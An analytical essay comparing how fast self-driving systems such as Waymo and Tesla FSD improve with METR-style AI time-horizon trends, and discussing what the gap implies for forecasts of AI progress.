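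Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars drive more safely than people on the city streets they serve, but it doesn't show how fast they are improving. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023. The rate is now 0.67, so a horizon based on injury crashes would have shrunk by almost 40%.

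The cars did not necessarily get worse. The earlier rate is based on about three crashes, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 1.2. Waymo also added cities, and the human benchmark rose from 2.80 to 3.77 over the same period. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's San Francisco routes but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a change in the mix of cities can by itself raise or lower the overall rate.

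Crash rates also depend on other people's mistakes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and about half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, many of which probably involve someone running into the back of the robotaxi. Even a perfect driver would have some of these crashes, so the distance between crashes would eventually level off however much the software improved.

Which company looks better can depend on which crashes are counted. Tesla's figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles counts crashes in which an airbag deployed or the car needed towing. Waymo's cars have a crash that deploys an airbag in any vehicle about every 3.4 million miles, but one that deploys an airbag in the Waymo itself only about every 20 million. Tesla's figure also includes highway miles and reflects the help of a human driver.

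Crash records also miss dangerous failures that don't end in a crash. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway, and regulators also cited a car that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May. According to Waymo, none of the recent incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't count toward its crash rate. A Tesla owner who took over in the same situations would probably have logged critical disengagements.

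## What the gap does and does not tell a forecaster

### Forecasting a Tesla without a driver

To turn a doubling time into a forecast, we need a target. Roth chose 48,000 miles per critical disengagement, as a stand-in for how reliable Waymo's cars were when it took out the safety drivers. FSD's v14 releases averaged 1,950 miles in June 2026. If *M* is the current figure, *B* the target and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

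$$T = D \log_2 \frac{B}{M}$$

The target is 24.6 times the current figure, or 4.6 doublings away.

| Assumed growth | Doubling time | Wait from June 2026 | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software trend since 2023 | 131 days | 1.7 years | early 2028 |
| FSD from v13.2.9 to v14 | 5–6 months | about 2 years | 2028 |
| Roth's weighted fit | 0.97 years | 4.5 years | end of 2030 |
| FSD from v10.12.2 to v13.2.9 | 22 months | 8.5 years | end of 2034 |

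Roth expects FSD to reach the target around 2031, with a 90% range of 2030 to 2033. That range looks too narrow, because Roth's prediction interval for miles per disengagement spans about a factor of 100 by 2032. If that means tenfold in each direction, an error that large could move the date by more than three years either way.

The growth rate affects the forecast much more than the starting level does, because the wait depends only on the logarithm of the starting level. If v14's true figure were half as high, FSD would need one more doubling, or about a year at Roth's rate, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add four and a half years. FSD goes seven times as far between critical disengagements in Texas as in California, but if it improves at Roth's rate in both states, it will reach the target in California less than three years after Texas.

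The growth rate is hard to estimate. When Kwa and colleagues first measured software time horizons, they used only models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling about every six months, but with 2024 models alone the doubling time was about three months. They thought the estimate was too unstable to extrapolate, so they built very short tasks that let them extend the trend back to 2019.

The target is also rough. Roth starts from 30,000 city miles between disengagements, which matches Waymo's testing in California in 2020, when the Detroit News reported 21 disengagements in 629,000 miles. But there is little sign that this figure was ever a threshold for removing the driver. Waymo's driverless miles began in Phoenix in 2020 but not in San Francisco until 2022, according to figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Between those years, Waymo's disengagement rate got worse,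 according to the market research firm IDTechEx. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, came close to that figure in 2020, with an average of 28,520 miles per disengagement, according to The Robot Report, but GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis four years later.

Roth then divides the 30,000 miles by 62%, the city share of FSD's miles, which assumes that highways cause no critical disengagements. If highways were as hard as cities, the target would be 30,000 miles and FSD would reach it about eight months sooner. The target could also be too low, and by a larger factor. Waymo's count included many harmless takeovers, so an equivalent target for critical takeovers could be several times higher. Each doubling of the target adds about a year at Roth's rate.

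If Electrek's unconfirmed estimate of 50,000 miles between critical interventions is right, FSD v15 passed Roth's target in November 2026, about four years earlier than forecast.

### Whether a doubling means the same thing in every domain

Comparing doubling times across domains makes sense only if a doubling is a similar amount of progress in each. Nguyen and Fithian propose two conditions for interpreting horizons, which they call predictiveness and comparability.

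Predictiveness means that human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. If it predicts difficulty poorly, one system can have a horizon ten times as long as another's but do barely better on tasks of either length, so the longer horizon reflects only a small gain in ability. Comparability means that multiplying the horizon by a given factor represents the same gain anywhere on the scale.

The length of METR's software tasks strongly predicts whether a system succeeds at them overall, but the relationship is weak between 2 and 30 minutes, which also makes the tasks less comparable. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost coincide with METR's horizons. So the software trend probably tracks ability, even if human time is a somewhat misleading unit for it.

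The horizon measure works less well in other domains. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on video questions and doubted that a horizon was a sound measure there. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa mentions a similar puzzle within software. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance jobs, the price of a job doesn't predict whether a model succeeds, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours.

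*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test outside software. The researchers collected answers from 41 language models to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Labor Department's catalog of what workers do, then asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers. The raters judged 60% of them usable without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and the effect of length was not statistically significant in half of the 22 job families.

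Their horizon nonetheless doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's software trend. The flat curve is largely responsible. When success barely depends on length, a small rise in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way along the time axis. In a logistic model, the doubling time is

$$D = \frac{|\beta| \log_{10} 2}{\delta}$$

where *β* is the change in the log-odds of success for a tenfold longer task and *δ* is the yearly gain in log-odds from newer models. Mertens and colleagues estimate *β* at −0.27 for their tasks and −1.08 for METR's. Their doubling time implies a *δ* of about 0.36. With METR's steeper slope, the same yearly gain would have produced a doubling time of about 11 months.

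Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. On tasks that take a human an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

By that measure, self-driving has improved faster than performance on these workplace tasks. When nearly every trip succeeds, doubling the distance between failures halves the failure rate on a trip of a given length, so FSD's rate of critical disengagements has halved every 12 to 22 months. The comparison is loose, since halving a failure rate of 40% may be a very different problem from halving one of 1%.

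The shape of the curve also explains a little of the gap between driving and software. Under a constant failure rate, the driving horizon has to grow 3.1-fold to raise success on a given trip from 50% to 80%. In METR's software data, the horizon has to grow about fivefold for the same improvement. If a driving system and a software agent both improved this much in the same time, the driving horizon would double 1.6 times and the software horizon 2.3 times, so driving's doubling time would be about 40% longer. But Kwa's preliminary doubling time for driving is more than three times as long as the one for software since 2023.

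Much of what makes driving hard, such as the kind of road, is unrelated to how long the trip takes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the time a task takes a human may not be the best measure for robotics, and the same could be true of driving.

### Why driving might improve more slowly

The proposed explanations are mostly conjecture. The best known comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He recalled a perfect demonstration drive in a Waymo around 2014 and guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years.

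The demand for high reliability explains why driverless cars arrived late better than it explains slow growth in their time horizon, because it raises the target without changing the growth rate. Each added nine of reliability cuts failures tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings of the horizon. If every nine takes the same work and the work goes on at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially, as it does in software. Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years, which he was clearly unsure of, would mean a doubling every six to nine months, faster than the tracker's figures.

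Growth would slow if later nines took more work, perhaps because the remaining failures are rare and unlike one another. Drago Anguelov, a vice president at Waymo, said in 2021 that handling situations with almost no examples was still an open research problem in machine learning. But Tesla probably has plenty of failures to study, because at v14's rate, every billion miles owners drive with FSD would produce about half a million critical disengagements.

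Karpathy expects production software to need its own march of nines, because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that generalizing from self-driving puts too much weight on one example. Driving requires an unusual degree of constant vigilance, even from humans, while software engineers can write tests and check their work before anyone relies on it. Christiano's argument seems right for most software, but less so for systems where one undetected error can do great damage.

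Another conjecture is that cars can't carry enough computing power. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so its model must be small. Patel guessed at tens of millions of parameters but admitted not knowing, and Karpathy thought the general point was roughly right. Power is also a constraint. By one commenter's rough estimate, a computer ten times as large would reduce a Tesla's range by about 6%. One objection is that Tesla could put expensive hardware into a few test cars, and a dramatic improvement would make an impressive demonstration. FSD v13.2 ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, so better hardware may have helped, but the software changed at the same time.

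Feedback from the real world is also slow and expensive to collect. A software agent can fail thousands of times in training with little harm, but a car's failure can injure someone. Karpathy said that working with bits is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, but he was describing how fast industries can adopt AI, not measuring training costs. Simulation reduces the problem, and Waymo already uses it to replay takeovers. The difficulty of getting real-world feedback plausibly slows progress in self-driving, but nobody in this debate has measured by how much.

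The explanation with the most support is about why time horizons in mathematics and software might grow unusually fast. One reader of Kwa's preliminary results argued that contest mathematics is about the easiest long task to train for, because it needs only text and has answers that a program can check. Kwa made a related point about benchmarks in a January note, writing that developers can turn any task that a program can grade into training material. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, agreed that companies concentrate on software and that measuring AI there can overstate its abilities elsewhere. These points leave open whether driving is slow by the standards of most other work.

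Spending may also matter. Rein pointed out that the money and computing power spent on AI training may have grown exponentially alongside horizons, and could be the cause of the trend. Kwa's comparison plots progress against calendar time, so it can't show whether self-driving horizons double more slowly because the problem is harder or because investment in it grew less.

Finally, driving's horizon may have grown more slowly because it started out longer. In Kwa's preliminary chart, horizons that started shorter tended to grow faster, and Tesla's probably started about 15 times longer than that of language models. But the chart covers only six domains, so this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

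### What follows for forecasts of AI

In May 2025, when the best models had software horizons of about an hour, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why AI had not automated most ten-minute tasks, such as writing emails. Ho gave three main reasons: horizons differ greatly between domains, many tasks need far more than 50% reliability, and real work depends on context that the AI lacks. For example, a good reply to an email may depend on a conversation the AI has no access to.

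Ho illustrated the first reason with an example from Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher, who had pointed out that computers in the early 1990s would already have had time horizons of hours or days if the horizons were measured on chess. That calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and time, but it shows why a long horizon in one domain is poor evidence about another.

Ho extended METR's curve and got a 99% horizon of under a minute for a model with a 50% horizon of an hour. Kwa warned in a January note that METR's data can't support such estimates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero. Yet Kwa says some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Driving is useful despite its flaws because it provides a record of several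 years at the high reliability that software benchmarks can't measure.

The driving result may mean that slow domains will delay broad automation, because many jobs mix different kinds of tasks and an employer still needs a person until AI can handle the slowest-improving part. The length of the delay depends on whether AI only starts at a lower level in those domains or also improves more slowly. In a reply to Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that economically valuable tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve at them at similar rates.

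If Kwa is right, the delay is limited. A domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's trails it by 6.6 doublings, or about 2.4 years at one doubling every 131 days. But a domain whose horizon doubles every 14 months falls further behind each year, because software's horizon doubles 2.8 times a year and the slower domain's doubles 0.9 times. Self-driving's slow growth up to mid-2025 is evidence against Kwa's prediction, though self-driving is only one domain and its growth has since sped up.

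The other reading is that the driving trend provides little evidence about the kind of AI progress that would matter most. Rein told Filan that METR's main concern is AI that speeds up AI research, which could make capabilities grow too quickly for people to evaluate or supervise. Speeding up that research takes skill at software and machine learning, which an AI system can have without being able to drive, so slow progress in driving would not hold the research back. Rein warned that shortages of computing power or data could still limit it, however capable the AI.

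A forecaster can consistently expect both fast progress in AI research and slow automation of physical work. But if AI speeds up AI research, it may also speed up work on driving. A forecast that extends today's driving trend to 2031 assumes that it won't.

Christiano's lost bets suggest how much driving should change a forecast. In 2016, Christiano made about a dozen even-odds bets that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Only Phoenix clearly qualified by then. Christiano had put the chance at 60%, and in hindsight would have said 30–40%. But Christiano considered 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. Progress has continued since then. Waymo's published driverless mileage through June 2026 covers five metropolitan areas, though this is not a full list of cities with a service.

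Christiano's main lesson was that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is larger than it looks from outside a field. The loss made Christiano a little more skeptical of fast AI progress in general, but as of 2023 Christiano still gave a 30% chance that AI would match the economic impact of cheap simulated human experts by July 2033. That seems a proportionate response to evidence from one domain, especially as Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying self-driving before making the forecast.

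Software forecasts are also sensitive to growth rates. Extending METR's original trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a work week, roughly two doublings short of a month. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a month in the summer of 2027. Forecasts beyond that point are even more sensitive to small assumptions. Kwa notes that in one prominent forecasting model, changing how much harder each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

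Kwa is also unsure what horizons of months or years would mean. METR's long tasks are self-contained, but most months-long human projects involve working with others. A system with a three-year horizon might need as much guidance from a manager as a human employee does, or none at all, and METR has no tasks that could show which.
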